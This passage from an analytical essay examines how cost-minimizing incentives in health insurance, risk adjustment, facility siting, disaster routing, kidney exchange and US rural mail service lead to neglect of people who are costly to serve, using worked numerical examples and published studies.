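A contractor paid a share of the savings has a weaker form of the incentive that capitation gives an insurer. Suppose the contractor keeps 10% of the savings, and a review costs $5 and averts a fifth of the bill on average. The contractor then profits from reviewing any request above $250, while an insurer that kept all the savings would profit from reviewing any request above $25. Either one earns ten times as much by refusing a treatment that costs ten times as much.

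The quality adjustment could offset this, depending on how it works. A flat deduction for poor performance would discourage mistakes, but it would be the same whether the mistake denied someone a cheap device or an operation. The penalty for a wrongful refusal would have to grow with the patient's loss to remove the extra reward for refusing expensive care. The clinician's review helps only if the clinician has time to disagree with the software and loses nothing by doing so.

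Researchers can compare use of the targeted services in the six states with use elsewhere, but a fall in use wouldn't on its own show that the contractors were cutting waste. The contractors might be blocking useful care, or some doctors might have stopped requesting the services because of the paperwork. Data on patients' pain, mobility and later treatment would help distinguish these explanations.

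In 2014, traditional Medicare began testing prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips. The test saved about $650 million over four years, and Medicare extended the requirement nationwide after the test met its conditions on cost, access and quality. Ambulance trips to scheduled appointments are easier to review than pain treatment, though, because a reviewer can check whether someone is able to travel by car, while pain relief is hard to verify from a file.

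### Cigna's refusals of cheap claims

Cigna's bulk refusal of small claims is the best-known case that doesn't fit the pattern of pressure on expensive care. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which the company considered it justified. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, a company doctor could sign off on the refusal as part of a batch, without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

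Potter notes that patients have sued Cigna, alleging that it refused claims at a rate of about one a second. Cigna has said that it used the system for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, and that it reviewed claims after patients had received them, so the reviews did not stop anyone from getting care. Even if nobody went without care, patients whose claims were refused may have to pay for tests they have already had.

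At an assumed $200 an hour, 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time costs about seven cents. That brings the break-even threshold almost to zero, so a $100 claim becomes worth refusing even if such refusals are usually reversed. If the 300,000 claims had averaged $100 (a made-up figure), refusing them all would have saved $30 million, about as much as sending 1,100 patients to skilled nursing facilities instead of long-term care hospitals.

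So PxDx counts against the simple version of the concentration claim, in which an insurer that minimizes cost targets only its sickest members. It fits the form view's prediction that insurers will scrutinize ordinary claims too once scrutiny is cheap. The harm to each patient is also smaller. A $100 bill would ruin few people, and few would spend hours contesting one, so a company can easily keep making small denials. An appeal takes about as much effort for a cheap test as for an expensive one, which discourages patients from contesting small denials, much as the fixed cost of review once discouraged insurers from scrutinizing small claims.

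### Property and injury claims

If the form view is right, the same pressure should appear in other kinds of insurance. A house that needs rebuilding or a spinal injury can produce a claim many times the average, and both leave much room to dispute what the damage is worth. But the evidence that insurers concentrate underpayment on these claims is limited, because there is little public data on refusals and settlements by claim size, and even less that compares them with an independent estimate of the person's loss.

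The closest thing to a documented case involves Colossus, a program that suggests a settlement range for an injury claim from details an adjuster enters. Critics have argued that insurers could adjust the program to produce lower offers. In 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to end a multistate regulatory examination of how it used Colossus. This shows that regulators were concerned about Allstate's oversight of the software, but the settlement doesn't prove that Allstate underpaid injured people or show whether any underpayment was worse for those with severe injuries.

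Comparing what people received with what they lost can also mislead, because liability policies have limits. Suppose a careless driver has $50,000 of coverage and injures someone who loses $400,000. The insurer owes at most $50,000, so the injured person recovers an eighth of the loss even if the insurer pays in full.

The limit also gives the insurer less reason to dispute the size of the largest claims. Arguing a $400,000 loss down by 20% would save nothing, because even the reduced amount is far above the limit, while the same reduction on a $50,000 loss would save $10,000. The insurer could still gain by denying that its driver was at fault, but disputing the value of an injury saves the most on claims near or below the limit. In this kind of insurance, pressure to reduce payments could fall hardest on people with moderate injuries, while those with the worst injuries lose most because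 the coverage runs out.

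## Whether paying insurers more for costly patients removes the pressure

A capitated insurer that refuses a hospital stay saves the price of one stay. If the patient leaves for another plan, the insurer saves everything she would have cost from then on, minus the payments it would have received for her. Risk selection means attracting customers who are cheap, or deterring those who are costly, relative to the payment received for them. Governments try to remove the incentive for this by paying plans more for people who are likely to be expensive.

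### How a plan can lose a patient without refusing her

A Medicare Advantage plan has to accept everyone in its area who applies, but it chooses which hospitals and specialists belong to its network. A plan without a leading cancer center may put off someone with a tumor but not a healthy 66-year-old. The plan can also place drugs for an expensive condition in the group for which patients pay the most, or be slow to arrange referrals, which sick people need far more often. None of this proves that a plan is trying to avoid sick people, since a small network may also get lower prices.

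Kuziemko, Meckel and Rossin-Slater (2017), in *Does Managed Care Widen Infant Health Disparities?*, model a plan that receives the same payment for every member and soon learns who is sick. The plan spends θ on a member's preventive care, which lowers her later treatment costs, c(θ). Better care also raises λ(θ), the chance that she stays. The plan keeps adding care until the last dollar brings back exactly a dollar:

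1 = −c′(θ) + δλ′(θ)V

Here −c′(θ) is the treatment cost that the last dollar of a member's care saves, and λ′(θ) is how much that dollar raises the chance that she stays in the plan. V is her future value to the plan if she stays, and δ discounts V for the chance that she leaves Medicaid altogether. V is lower for sick members and can be negative, so the plan stops adding care sooner for them.

Suppose the plan receives $6,000 a year per member, and a healthy member costs it $4,000 and a sick one $10,000. Spending another $100 on either member's care makes that member 5 percentage points more likely to stay another year. For the healthy member, the higher chance of staying adds $100 in expected profit, so the plan gains if the care saves any money on treatment. For the sick member, it adds $200 in expected losses, so the plan gains only if the care saves more than $300 on treatment.

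The model assumes that the sick member can switch to another plan and that regulators can't see how a plan treats each person. Risk adjustment is meant to raise the payment for her by exactly her extra cost. If it did, V would be the same for both members, and so would their care.

### Births in Texas

Medicaid is the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes. In 1995 Texas voted to move it from payment per service to competing capitated plans, one group of counties at a time, in an order set by a state agency. This let Kuziemko and colleagues compare births before and after each county switched, using the other counties to account for statewide changes. Their data cover 2.8 million babies conceived between 1993 and 2001.

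Plans in the same area received the same payment for every newborn. But hospital charges for Black newborns were 81% higher than for Hispanic newborns, an average difference of $4,218. Very sick babies accounted for much of the difference, which was about $250 at the median and $76,341 at the 99th percentile.

After the switch, mortality among children of US-born Black mothers rose by 15%, or about 18 deaths per 10,000 births, and premature births rose by 7%. Among children of US-born Hispanic mothers, mortality fell by 22%, or about 15 deaths per 10,000 births, and premature births fell by 7%. The mortality figures include some deaths after infancy because the researchers matched birth records to any death certificate filed by 2010.

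Hispanic births outnumbered Black births by more than two to one, so on these estimates total deaths across the two groups fell, and an official who looked only at the average would have called the reform a success.

Children of foreign-born Hispanic mothers, most of whom could not get Medicaid, showed no similar improvement. The researchers also assigned the counties random switching dates 500 times, and none of those runs produced as large a divergence. When the researchers did not adjust for each county's own trend, the gap in mortality still widened significantly, but the separate changes for Black and Hispanic children were smaller and could have been due to chance.

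It is clearer that outcomes diverged than why they did. A change in who was having babies is an unlikely explanation, since Black mothers' measured risks, if anything, improved slightly relative to Hispanic mothers'. General cost-cutting wouldn't explain why Hispanic children did better. Managed care's narrow networks and referral requirements might suit healthy patients and fail sick ones, however insurers are paid. California partly tests this idea, because its plans could pass costs above a certain percentile back to the state. Researchers there found no difference between the effects of the switch to managed care on Black and Hispanic infants, and both groups tended to do worse. This suggests that payment caused the divergence in Texas, although the two states differed in other ways.

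Discrimination by plans or doctors would produce much the same pattern as risk selection. Kuziemko and colleagues could not observe what plans did, but they did compare websites. Driscoll, a plan serving counties near the Mexican border, advertised free baby showers, prenatal classes and transportation. Parkland, which served Dallas and whose area had a much larger share of Black residents, offered pregnant women only a gift for completing a class. This suggests that plans knew which members they wanted, but it is weak evidence for a difference in death rates.

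The effects seem to have lasted into school. Ballis (2024), in *Early Life Health Conditions and Racial Gaps in Education*, found that the switch worsened Black children's cognitive and noncognitive outcomes, while Hispanic children's noncognitive outcomes improved and they went further in education. The effects were concentrated in school districts that did less to improve the results of children from the same racial or ethnic group.

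### A cancer hospital in New York

*Adverse Selection and Network Design Under Regulated Plan Prices* (Kreider, Layton and colleagues, 2022) examines what happened when a large Medicaid plan in New York City added a famous cancer hospital at the start of 2005. None of the city's 18 Medicaid plans had covered the hospital before. The plan's market share rose from 3.6% to 5.4% among Medicaid members with cancer but barely changed among other members. People with the most expensive cancers were especially likely to join.

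The newcomers each cost the plan about $800 a month, and it received about $203 a month for each. At the peak, the plan was losing roughly $172,000 a month. After it dropped the hospital in early 2006, its share of cancer patients fell back. No other Medicaid plan covered the hospital over the next eight years, even though New York phased in risk adjustment between 2008 and 2011.

The newcomers added only about 1% to the plan's membership. Over a year, the loss would have been about $2 million, which was small next to revenue of $62 million but was about 15% of the plan's profit. In an ordinary market, the plan could have raised its premium a little to cover the loss. But Medicaid members pay no premium and the state fixes the payment, so covering the hospital could make money only if the people it attracted were profitable.

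The study did not measure whether patients' health suffered. Most of the newcomers would have used the hospital anyway, through the part of Medicaid that still paid per service, and the researchers estimate that the plan's coverage raised total Medicaid use of the hospital by at most 22%. The loss of access may have been small at the time, but it would be larger in a state where everyone on Medicaid has to join a capitated plan.

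### Who leaves Medicare Advantage

A Medicare Advantage member unhappy with her plan can return to traditional Medicare, and the government then pays her bills. The newest figures on who does so come from a study published in August 2026, which followed 219,942 members who developed a complex condition such as heart failure or Alzheimer's disease in 2019 and 834,984 who did not (Managed Healthcare Executive, *Medicare Advantage enrollees more likely to leave after new complex diagnosis*, 2026).

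A new condition raised the probability of leaving a plan by 3.3 percentage points, almost all of it from people moving to traditional Medicare. The increase was 1.4 points for people with one new condition and 12.8 points for those with four or more, though the latter group had only 1,010 people. Alzheimer's disease had the largest effect of any single condition, at 8.6 points. Members left plans with high official quality ratings at about the same rate as plans with middling ratings. The data end in 2021.

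Many sick members who want to leave for traditional Medicare can't afford to. Traditional Medicare has no limit on what patients pay out of pocket, so most people in it have additional coverage, often a private policy called Medigap. In most states, a Medigap insurer can turn down sick applicants who didn't buy a policy when they first joined Medicare. Connecticut, Maine, Massachusetts and New York require insurers to accept these applicants.

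*Medigap Protection and Plan Switching Among Medicare Advantage Enrollees With Cancer* (Kwon, Jazowski and colleagues, 2025) used that difference to study about 180,000 members with newly diagnosed cancer. In three of the four protected states, the yearly rate of switching to traditional Medicare rose from 2.1% before diagnosis to 4.7% afterwards. In the other states it hardly changed (1.8% and 1.7%). Low departure rates are therefore poor evidence that sick members are content. The barrier limits risk selection because the plan must keep paying for these patients, but it does so by keeping some of them in plans they would otherwise leave.

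In 2022 Medicare spent 27% more per person on people who had left Medicare Advantage than on people who had been in traditional Medicare throughout, a difference of $2,585, according to KFF figures reported by the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024). KFF found that a difference remained after controlling for health risk. Some of it could be an effect of leaving, though, if people were catching up on care they couldn't get from their plan.

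Sick people have more reason to want a free choice of doctor, whatever a plan intends, so these departures don't show that plans tried to drive anyone out. Some people also return. In *Should I stay or should I go again*, 9.0% of people in traditional Medicare who had been in Medicare Advantage a year earlier rejoined it, while 3.2% of those with no recent membership joined. Among long-term nursing home residents in conventional Medicare Advantage plans, the share leaving for traditional Medicare each year fell from 22.0% in 2010–2011 to 11.6% in 2021–2022, according to *Disenrollment From Special Needs and Other Medicare Advantage Plans*.

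Plan closures have recently forced far more people out of their plans than illness has. *Disruptions in Medicare Advantage Coverage in 2026* (James, 2026) reports that closures forced 2.9 million members, about one in ten, to change coverage for 2026, compared with an average of 1% a year from 2018 to 2024. Closures remove healthy members along with sick ones, so these numbers don't measure risk selection.

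### What risk adjustment changes

Before 2004, Medicare based its payments to private plans mainly on age, sex and a few other personal details, which explained about 1% of the variation in people's spending. It then phased in a formula that also used about 70 groups of diagnoses and explained 11%. Brown, Duggan and colleagues use three imaginary patients in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* to show how the change affected plans. The table gives their example in dollars.

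| Patient | Yearly cost | Flat payment | Plan's gain | Risk-adjusted payment | Plan's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | $5,000 | $8,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Cancer in remission | $6,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $9,500 | $3,500 |
| Cancer, in chemotherapy | $13,000 | $8,000 | −$5,000 | $9,500 | −$3,500 |

The flat payment is the average cost of all three patients. With risk adjustment, the government pays the average cost for each diagnosis, so both cancer patients have the same score and the plan receives $9,500 for each. The healthy patient is no longer especially profitable, and the plan loses less on the patient in chemotherapy.

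But the most profitable member is now the patient in remission. Suppose the plan must spend $2,000 on advertising and special benefits to attract each such patient, but only $1,000 to attract each healthy person. Before the change, it would pursue healthy people, and the government would overpay by $3,000 for each one. After the change, it would pursue patients in remission, and the government would overpay by $3,500 for each one. The plan's profit per member would fall from $2,000 to $1,500 because it would spend more to attract each one.

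The patient in chemotherapy still leaves the plan $7,000 worse off than the patient in remission. Any formula that gives two people the same score pays the plan the same amount for both, so it doesn't offset the difference in what they cost.

Overpayments can also fall. If the two cancer patients had cost $7,000 and $12,000, the overpayment would have fallen to $2,500. Whether overpayments rise or fall depends on how much costs vary among people with the same score, and in Medicare costs vary most among people with high scores.

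Brown and colleagues tested this on survey and claims data from 1994 to 2006. Before 2004, people who moved from traditional Medicare to private plans had lower risk scores than those who stayed, and the change in payment closed about a third of that gap. But the people who moved still cost about $2,800 a year less than those who stayed, much as before. Relative to their risk scores, their costs had fallen by more than $1,200.

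One group of diagnoses combined breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, although breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After 2004, women in that group became more likely to join private plans, but men did not. The sickest people, those with the highest 1% of scores, still cost nearly $6,000 more than the new formula paid.

The researchers estimate that stronger selection raised overpayments by $317 per member a year, using deaths as a stand-in for costs they couldn't observe. Medicare also raised its payment rates generally in those years. With that included, the increase was at least $736, or about 9% of average spending, so selection accounted for less than half of it. For 2007 and 2008, one analysis found about as much selection as before and another found less. Payments had risen further by then, and a plan that makes money on almost everyone has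 little reason to be selective, but protecting costly patients this way is expensive.

### The formula in 2026

MedPAC (2026) estimates that Medicare will spend 14% more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would spend on them in traditional Medicare, a difference of $76 billion. Favorable selection, meaning members cost less than their risk scores predict, raises payments by roughly 11%. Most of the rest comes from plans recording more diagnoses.

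Insurers dispute the size of the selection effect. In *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*, Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues (2026) estimate it at 4.9% to 5.8% for 2020 to 2022, compared with 8.2% to 8.8% when they tried to reproduce MedPAC's method. They work for Humana, which would lose money if Congress acted on the higher figure. MedPAC's method relies on people who switched from traditional Medicare, who are only about a third of members. The Humana method uses records of care that may be incomplete. Under both estimates, members still cost less than their risk scores predict.

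Neither estimate measures how hard plans try to attract healthy people, who may choose the plans on their own for a low premium and a gym membership. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) acknowledges that in many cases the available data can't separate these causes.

Medicare has phased in a revised version of the formula, fully in force since the start of 2026, that reduces payments for diagnoses private plans record much more often than traditional Medicare does, as *Ten high-priority areas for health policy research in 2026-2027* describes. This should reduce the reward for recording extra diagnoses, but it gives plans no new reason to want the more expensive of two patients with the same diagnosis.

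A better risk adjustment formula might still not be enough. Kreider and colleagues simulated how accurate risk adjustment would have to be before the New York plan made money on the patients whom the cancer hospital attracted. Risk adjustment had to be perfect, or nearly perfect with average profit margins above 15%. A bonus for covering the hospital worked far more cheaply. At $10 per member per month, about 2% of average costs, it would bring the plan $250,000 a month for its 25,000 members, more than enough to cover the loss. But the state would have to decide which hospitals and services deserve a bonus, and patients who needed other hospitals or services would gain nothing.

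Even with a perfect formula, an insurer would still save money by refusing care, because its payment doesn't depend on which treatments it approves. The insurer in the opening example would still save $27,000 by refusing to cover the long-term care hospital. It would no longer gain by driving the patient away. That might make it more careful with her, but only if it thought she could leave.

### Reinsurance and high-cost pools

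Reinsurance reimburses a plan for part of a member's bills above a threshold. A high-cost pool does the same with money that insurers pay into a shared fund. The US marketplaces for individual insurance have had such a pool since 2018, and it refunds 60% of a member's costs above $1 million. Because these payments depend on actual bills, they can differ between patients with the same risk score.

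Suppose the government refunds 80% of each cancer patient's costs above $10,000. The patient in chemotherapy costs $13,000, so the plan gets $2,400 back and pays $10,600 itself. To keep its total spending the same, the government lowers the payment for both cancer patients from $9,500 to $8,300. The plan now gains $2,300 on the patient in remission and loses $2,300 on the one in chemotherapy. The difference in profit between the two patients has shrunk from $7,000 to $4,600, so the plan has less reason to prefer the one in remission.

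Unlike risk adjustment, reinsurance also weakens the incentive to refuse care. If the 78-year-old woman's bills had already passed the threshold, refusing the long-term care hospital would save her insurer $5,400 instead of $27,000. A review that costs $200 and cuts a bill by 20% on average would then break even on a $5,000 bill instead of a $1,000 one.

The plan would also have less reason to question an inflated bill or an unnecessary stay, because it would pay only a fifth of any cost above the threshold. A higher threshold preserves more of the incentive to control costs but protects fewer people. For example, a pool that starts at $1 million would not protect a patient who needs a $43,000 stay.

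Direct evidence that reinsurance protects patients is scarce. California had an arrangement similar to reinsurance, and the gap between Black and Hispanic infants did not widen there as it did in Texas. But both groups tended to do worse after the switch to capitation, so capitation still did harm even when plans were relieved of their largest bills.

Congress recently reduced reinsurance for prescription drugs. Medicare used to refund its private drug plans 80% of a member's drug spending above a catastrophic threshold. Since January 2025 it has refunded 20% for brand-name drugs and 40% for generics, and the plans pay 60%. Plans now have much more reason to bargain over the price of an expensive drug. They also have more reason to avoid the people who take it, unless the risk-adjusted payment for those people rises to cover the added cost.

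## Whether routing, siting and matching neglect people who are costly to serve

Routing, siting and matching test the form view's prediction that optimizing totals and averages leads to neglect of small groups even when nobody wants to neglect them. An insurer keeps the money when it refuses a hospital stay, but a planner choosing a depot site or a program pairing kidney donors with patients gains nothing by serving someone badly. If people who are costly to serve still do badly in these fields, profit from refusals can't be the reason.

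### One depot and ten customers

Nine customers live at kilometer 0 of a straight road and one lives at kilometer 100. A company can afford one depot. If it builds at kilometer x, nine people live x kilometers away and one lives 100 − x away, so

mean distance = (9x + 100 − x)/10 = 10 + 0.8x

If the company minimizes total distance, it builds at 0, because each kilometer it moves the site toward the remote customer brings the site closer to one person and farther from nine. If it minimizes the longest distance to any customer, it builds at 50.

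| Depot at kilometer | Distance for each of the nine | Distance for the remote customer | Mean distance | Worst distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 18 | 90 |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 34 | 70 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

So the company can protect the remote customer, but moving 50 kilometers closer to her puts it a combined 450 kilometers farther from the other nine.

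The location that minimizes total distance would still be kilometer 0 even if she lived at kilometer 1,000. In the earlier timetable example, the company would have rejected the change if the ten unlucky customers had faced a long enough wait. Here, no distance is great enough to move the depot, because each kilometer it moves toward her adds nine kilometers to the others' total.

Planners can also minimize a mixture, such as w times the worst distance plus (1 − w) times the mean, but in this example that doesn't produce a compromise. Moving the depot one kilometer toward her lowers the worst distance by 1 and raises the mean by 0.8, so any w below 4/9 leaves the depot at 0 and any w above 4/9 moves it to 50. A limit on the worst distance gives the planner finer control. If nobody may live more than 70 kilometers away, the site with the lowest mean distance is kilometer 30.

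### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis proposed a general measure of this trade-off in *The Price of Fairness* (2011). It is the share of the largest possible total benefit that a fair choice gives up:

price of fairness = (largest total − total under the fair choice) / largest total

In the depot example, each customer could score 1 if the depot is next door and 0 if it is 100 kilometers away. The depot at 0 then scores 9 in total and the depot at 50 scores 5, so the price of fairness is 4/9, or 44%. But the same move multiplies the mean distance by five, so the apparent price of fairness depends a good deal on the scale.

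How much a fair site lowers the total score also depends on the definition of fairness. Max-min fairness, like Rawls's maximin principle, does as much as possible for whoever is worst off, which puts the depot at kilometer 50. Proportional fairness allows a change only if the percentage gains add up to more than the percentage losses, which puts the depot at kilometer 10. Moving it one kilometer farther would raise the remote customer's score by 10% and lower each of the nine others' scores by about 1.1%, so the gains and losses would cancel out. The total score at kilometer 10 is 8.2, only about 9% below the highest possible total, but the remote customer still lives 90 kilometers from the depot.

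Bertsimas and colleagues also worked out how high the price can go. Their bounds assume that everyone could get the same maximum benefit if nobody else mattered, and that any blend of two possible allocations is also possible. With n people, the price is at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness

1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness

| People | Highest price of max-min fairness | Highest price of proportional fairness |
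|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 9% |
| 10 | 67% | 47% |
| 100 | 96% | 81% |

(Later work, *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024), sharpens the second bound and covers people whose maximum benefits differ.)

Max-min fairness can reduce the total more when half the group is expensive to serve than when only one remote customer is. Suppose that fully serving each of five people takes a tenth of the budget, and fully serving any one of five others takes all of it. The largest total, 5.5, comes from serving the first five fully and spending the remaining half of the budget on one of the others. Equal service gives each of the ten people 18% of full service, for a total of 1.8, so the loss reaches the 67% limit. The typical worry about an expensive tail concerns only a few people.

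### Relief trucks

The usual routing program minimizes a fleet's total driving distance. In *Vehicle Routing Problems That Minimize the Completion Time*, Wang (2016) instead studies minimizing the longest single route, which matters when the last delivery is urgent.

Suppose one truck carries water to three villages on a ring road. The drive takes one hour from the depot to the first village, then five to the second, five to the third and one back to the depot. This 12-hour loop is the shortest route, and the villages get their water after 1, 6 and 11 hours. If the driver instead visits the first village, doubles back past the depot to the third and then goes on to the second, the trip takes 14 hours. The first, second and third villages then get their water after 1, 8 and 3 hours. The two extra hours of driving cut the average wait from six hours to four and the longest from 11 to eight.

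The village that waits 11 hours on the cheapest route is only an hour from the depot, but it waits because the driver reaches it last. The expensive village, on the far side of the ring, does better on the cheapest route than on the fairer one. Cheap routing can therefore hurt people without singling out those who are costly to serve. A driver who reversed direction every other trip would share the long wait between the first and last villages at no extra cost.

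Campbell, Vandenbussche and Hermann (2008), in *Routing for Relief Efforts*, question whether cost-minimizing routes suit disasters, where deliveries have to be fast and fair. They compare these routes with ones that minimize the latest or the average arrival time. They prove limits on how badly the cheapest route can do on those measures and examine how much the alternatives can add to routing costs.

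For a single truck, making the last delivery as early as possible adds at most 50% to the driving time of the shortest round trip, provided that travel takes as long in either direction and detours never save time. If the shortest round trip takes C hours, the route with the earliest last delivery finishes delivering within C hours. The drive home then takes at most C/2, because the shortest round trip passes through both the depot and the last stop, and one of the two ways around it between them must take no more than half the total time. In the ring-road example, the increase is 17%. The extra driving is probably worthwhile after an earthquake, but it might not be for a weekly delivery of garden furniture.

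### Where to station ambulances

Ambulance planners often care whether help arrives within a time limit. Church and ReVelle's *The Maximal Covering Location Problem* (1974) presents a model for choosing sites for a fixed number of facilities so that as many people as possible live within a set distance of one. The model treats someone just outside that distance the same as someone 50 kilometers outside it. The paper also gives a version that requires everyone to live within a second, longer distance, which limits how far anyone can be from a facility.

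However, stationing ambulances in a town doesn't always mean that the planner has neglected the countryside. Suppose a county has two ambulances, and nine of every ten calls come from the town and one from a remote valley. An ambulance takes five minutes to reach a call in the place where it is stationed and 35 minutes to reach one in the other. With both ambulances in town, callers in the valley wait 35 minutes and the average wait is 8 minutes. (This ignores the times when both are out.)

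Now suppose the county moves one ambulance to the valley, and the one left in town is already out when 30% of the town's calls come in. Those callers have to wait for the ambulance from the valley. The move protects the valley, but it raises the average wait to 13.1 minutes and the share of callers who wait 35 minutes from 10% to 27%.

The result depends on how busy the town is. If its ambulance were already out when fewer than one in nine calls came in, splitting the pair would lower the average wait as well as protect the valley. Judging whether an objective is to blame for slow rural ambulances therefore requires knowing about demand as well as distance.

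### Kidney exchange

Some people who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate, but their body would reject that relative's kidney. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. It can arrange a cycle, in which each donor gives to the next pair's patient, or a chain, which starts with a donor who has no patient of their own. According to *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (McElfresh and Dickerson, 2017), exchanges accounted for about a tenth of living-donor transplants in the United States.

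Software chooses the cycles and chains, usually to get the most transplants, sometimes with extra weight for certain patients. Highly sensitized patients, whose blood is very likely to react against a random donor's organ, are at risk of being passed over. Their median wait is about three times as long as other patients'.

Suppose an unattached donor's kidney suits two people. One is a highly sensitized woman whose own donor suits nobody in the pool. The other is a man whose donor can give to a second patient, whose donor can give to a third. Giving the kidney to the woman produces one transplant and giving it to the man produces three, so the program picks the man. If the next unattached donor presents the same choice, the program passes over the woman again. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that patients like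 her can be passed over repeatedly.

In kidney exchange, the objective can clearly cause neglect. Nobody in the exchange profits when the woman waits, and counting each transplant once is not an obvious mistake. But she would wait longer under any rule because so few kidneys suit her. The threefold difference in waiting times combines the effects of the objective and her biology, so it doesn't measure the harm that the software does.

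The share of transplants lost by putting her first, called the price of fairness, depends on the pool. In the example it is two-thirds, because the program performs one transplant instead of three. McElfresh and Dickerson prove that with longer chains, giving sensitized patients strict priority can lose nearly all the transplants. But earlier researchers had shown that in a standard mathematical model of a large pool with many compatible pairs, the loss is at most 2/33, or about 6%. McElfresh and Dickerson found that unattached donors never raise that limit, and that the loss falls to zero once there is more than one such donor for every eight pairs. In a pool like that, the program can usually match sensitized patients without reducing the total. Real exchanges have far fewer possible matches, so their loss can be much larger.

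An exchange could count each transplant to a sensitized patient as more than one. The woman in the example would still miss out on a transplant at a weight of two but would get one at four. A committee setting the weight can't easily predict how many transplants it will give up, and McElfresh and Dickerson show that in the worst case the loss is again almost total. They propose a rule that favors sensitized patients but switches back to maximizing transplants when favoring them would give up too many. Policymakers set one number that limits the loss, and in tests on data from a large American exchange, the rule stayed within that limit.

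Patients who are running out of time also have a claim to priority. *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange* (2019) argues that, in theory, an exchange does better to put them ahead of patients who are hard to match. The survey describes another study in which giving more weight to waiting times made the average wait much shorter but produced fewer transplants. Fairer solutions for sensitized patients also tend to use longer cycles and chains. Longer cycles are harder to carry out because all the operations in a cycle have to happen at once, and one withdrawal stops the whole cycle.

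The opportunity-cost argument is stronger here than for Medicare Advantage, because a kidney that doesn't go to the sensitized woman visibly goes to someone else who needs it.

### Rural mail in the United States

The US Postal Service delivers to more than 167 million addresses six days a week at uniform prices. Its universal service duty stops it from dropping addresses that are expensive to serve, but not from delivering to them more slowly.

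Until 2025, trucks brought mail to most post offices in the morning and picked up outgoing mail in the afternoon. Letter volume had fallen so far that many trucks ran almost empty. According to Postal Service evidence summarized in the Postal Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Opinion on the Operational and Service Standard Changes* (2025), the Service ran 12.68 million local trips in fiscal 2023 for about $2.8 billion, or roughly $220 a trip, and the trucks were 21.4% full on average.

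The Postal Service proposed a single truck trip for areas with a post office more than 50 miles by road from a regional processing center. The truck that drops off the morning's mail would also collect what customers had posted the day before, about 12 to 18 hours later than under the old schedule. To estimate the savings, planners entered wages, fuel costs, opening hours and driving times into commercial routing software, which produced low-cost schedules and predicted average savings of 33% for 23 pilot locations.

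In this kind of model, a customer's wait enters through the service standard, the number of days the Postal Service allows itself to deliver a letter, rather than as a cost. The old standards required same-day collection, so the Postal Service added a day for single letters posted in the affected areas, while keeping the overall maximum of five days. This fits the counting view well, because a later deadline adds no cost in the model.

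The Postal Service and its regulator disagreed about whom this would hurt. The Postal Service weighted its figures by mail volume and concluded that most of the impact would fall on urban communities. The regulator counted each pair of origin and destination ZIP codes once and found that rural pairs were much more likely to get slower service. It argued that weighting by volume hides the places that send little mail.

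But the Postal Service's own figures show the same imbalance. It estimated that 39.3% of single-piece First-Class Mail, the letters and cards that people send one at a time, would slow down. Rural areas sent 15% of this mail but 25% of the part that would slow down. The last two rows of the table follow from these percentages and the matching ones for faster mail.

| Single-piece First-Class Mail | Rural | Non-rural |
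|---|---|---|
| ZIP code pairs with slower service | 64.0% | 38.3% |
| ZIP code pairs with faster service | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Mail with slower service | about 65% | about 35% |
| Mail with faster service | about 1% | about 6% |

Most of the slower letters come from cities and suburbs because most letters do. A rural letter is still nearly twice as likely to be one of them. (The commission thought the volume data were unreliable, but in this case the two methods agree.)

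In its *Response of the United States Postal Service to the Advisory Opinion* (2025), the Postal Service called the effect on service relatively minor. It pointed out that the 50-mile rule also covers places that aren't rural, and that earlier departures from the processing centers would speed up mail going to rural addresses. It estimated that all its network changes together would save nearly $4 billion a year, and warned that without these savings it faced eventual ruin. The regulator judged the savings speculative and noted that, even if fully achieved, they would equal about 4.4% of operating expenses.

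Government Executive's *IG, regulator bash USPS plans to slow some mail delivery* (2025) reports that the Postal Service's inspector general found none of the promised savings in the pilot. According to Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication, First-Class service got worse in the regions the inspector general analyzed, especially for single letters from rural areas.

The Postal Service went ahead in April 2025. The change ended afternoon collection at more than 24,000 post offices, according to *U.S. Postal Service*, a September 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit agency. *Assessment of Postal Service's Network Changes*, published the same month by the USPS Office of Inspector General, found that service had declined as the network changed, most noticeably in rural communities.

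It also found that annual transportation costs had fallen by $755 million between fiscal 2021 and 2025, or about $3 billion after inflation. Judging by the accounts, slower rural collection probably contributed little to this. Spending on air transport fell by $1.6 billion as mail moved to trucks, while highway spending rose by about $650 million. The new collection schedule had been in force for only about half of fiscal 2025, so its full savings may not show yet. But the rural delays had already begun, and the Postal Service's overall finances had not improved.

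National service figures are less informative about the rural change. On-time delivery of single letters and postcards dropped from 89.5% in fiscal 2019 to 81.0% in 2024, before the new schedule went nationwide. Post & Parcel's *PRC* (2026) reports that the Postal Service missed all four of its core performance goals in fiscal 2025. Delivery then improved for every mail product during the 2025 holiday season. But a later deadline raises the on-time score even if no letter moves faster, and Supply Chain Dive notes that the new standards contributed to the improvement, as did lower volume.

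Cost minimization explains the rural slowdown better than it explains any other case in this section. The Postal Service selected places by their distance from a processing center and gave cost as the reason. Low density is part of that explanation, because a full truck from a distant town would cost little per letter. On the regulator's finer scale, the share of slower pairs rises from 47.0% in the most urban areas to 72.9% in thinly settled areas around small towns, but then falls to 67.4% in the most remote areas. The regulator suggests that service there may already have been so slow that there was less left to cut.

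### Amazon's fastest deliveries

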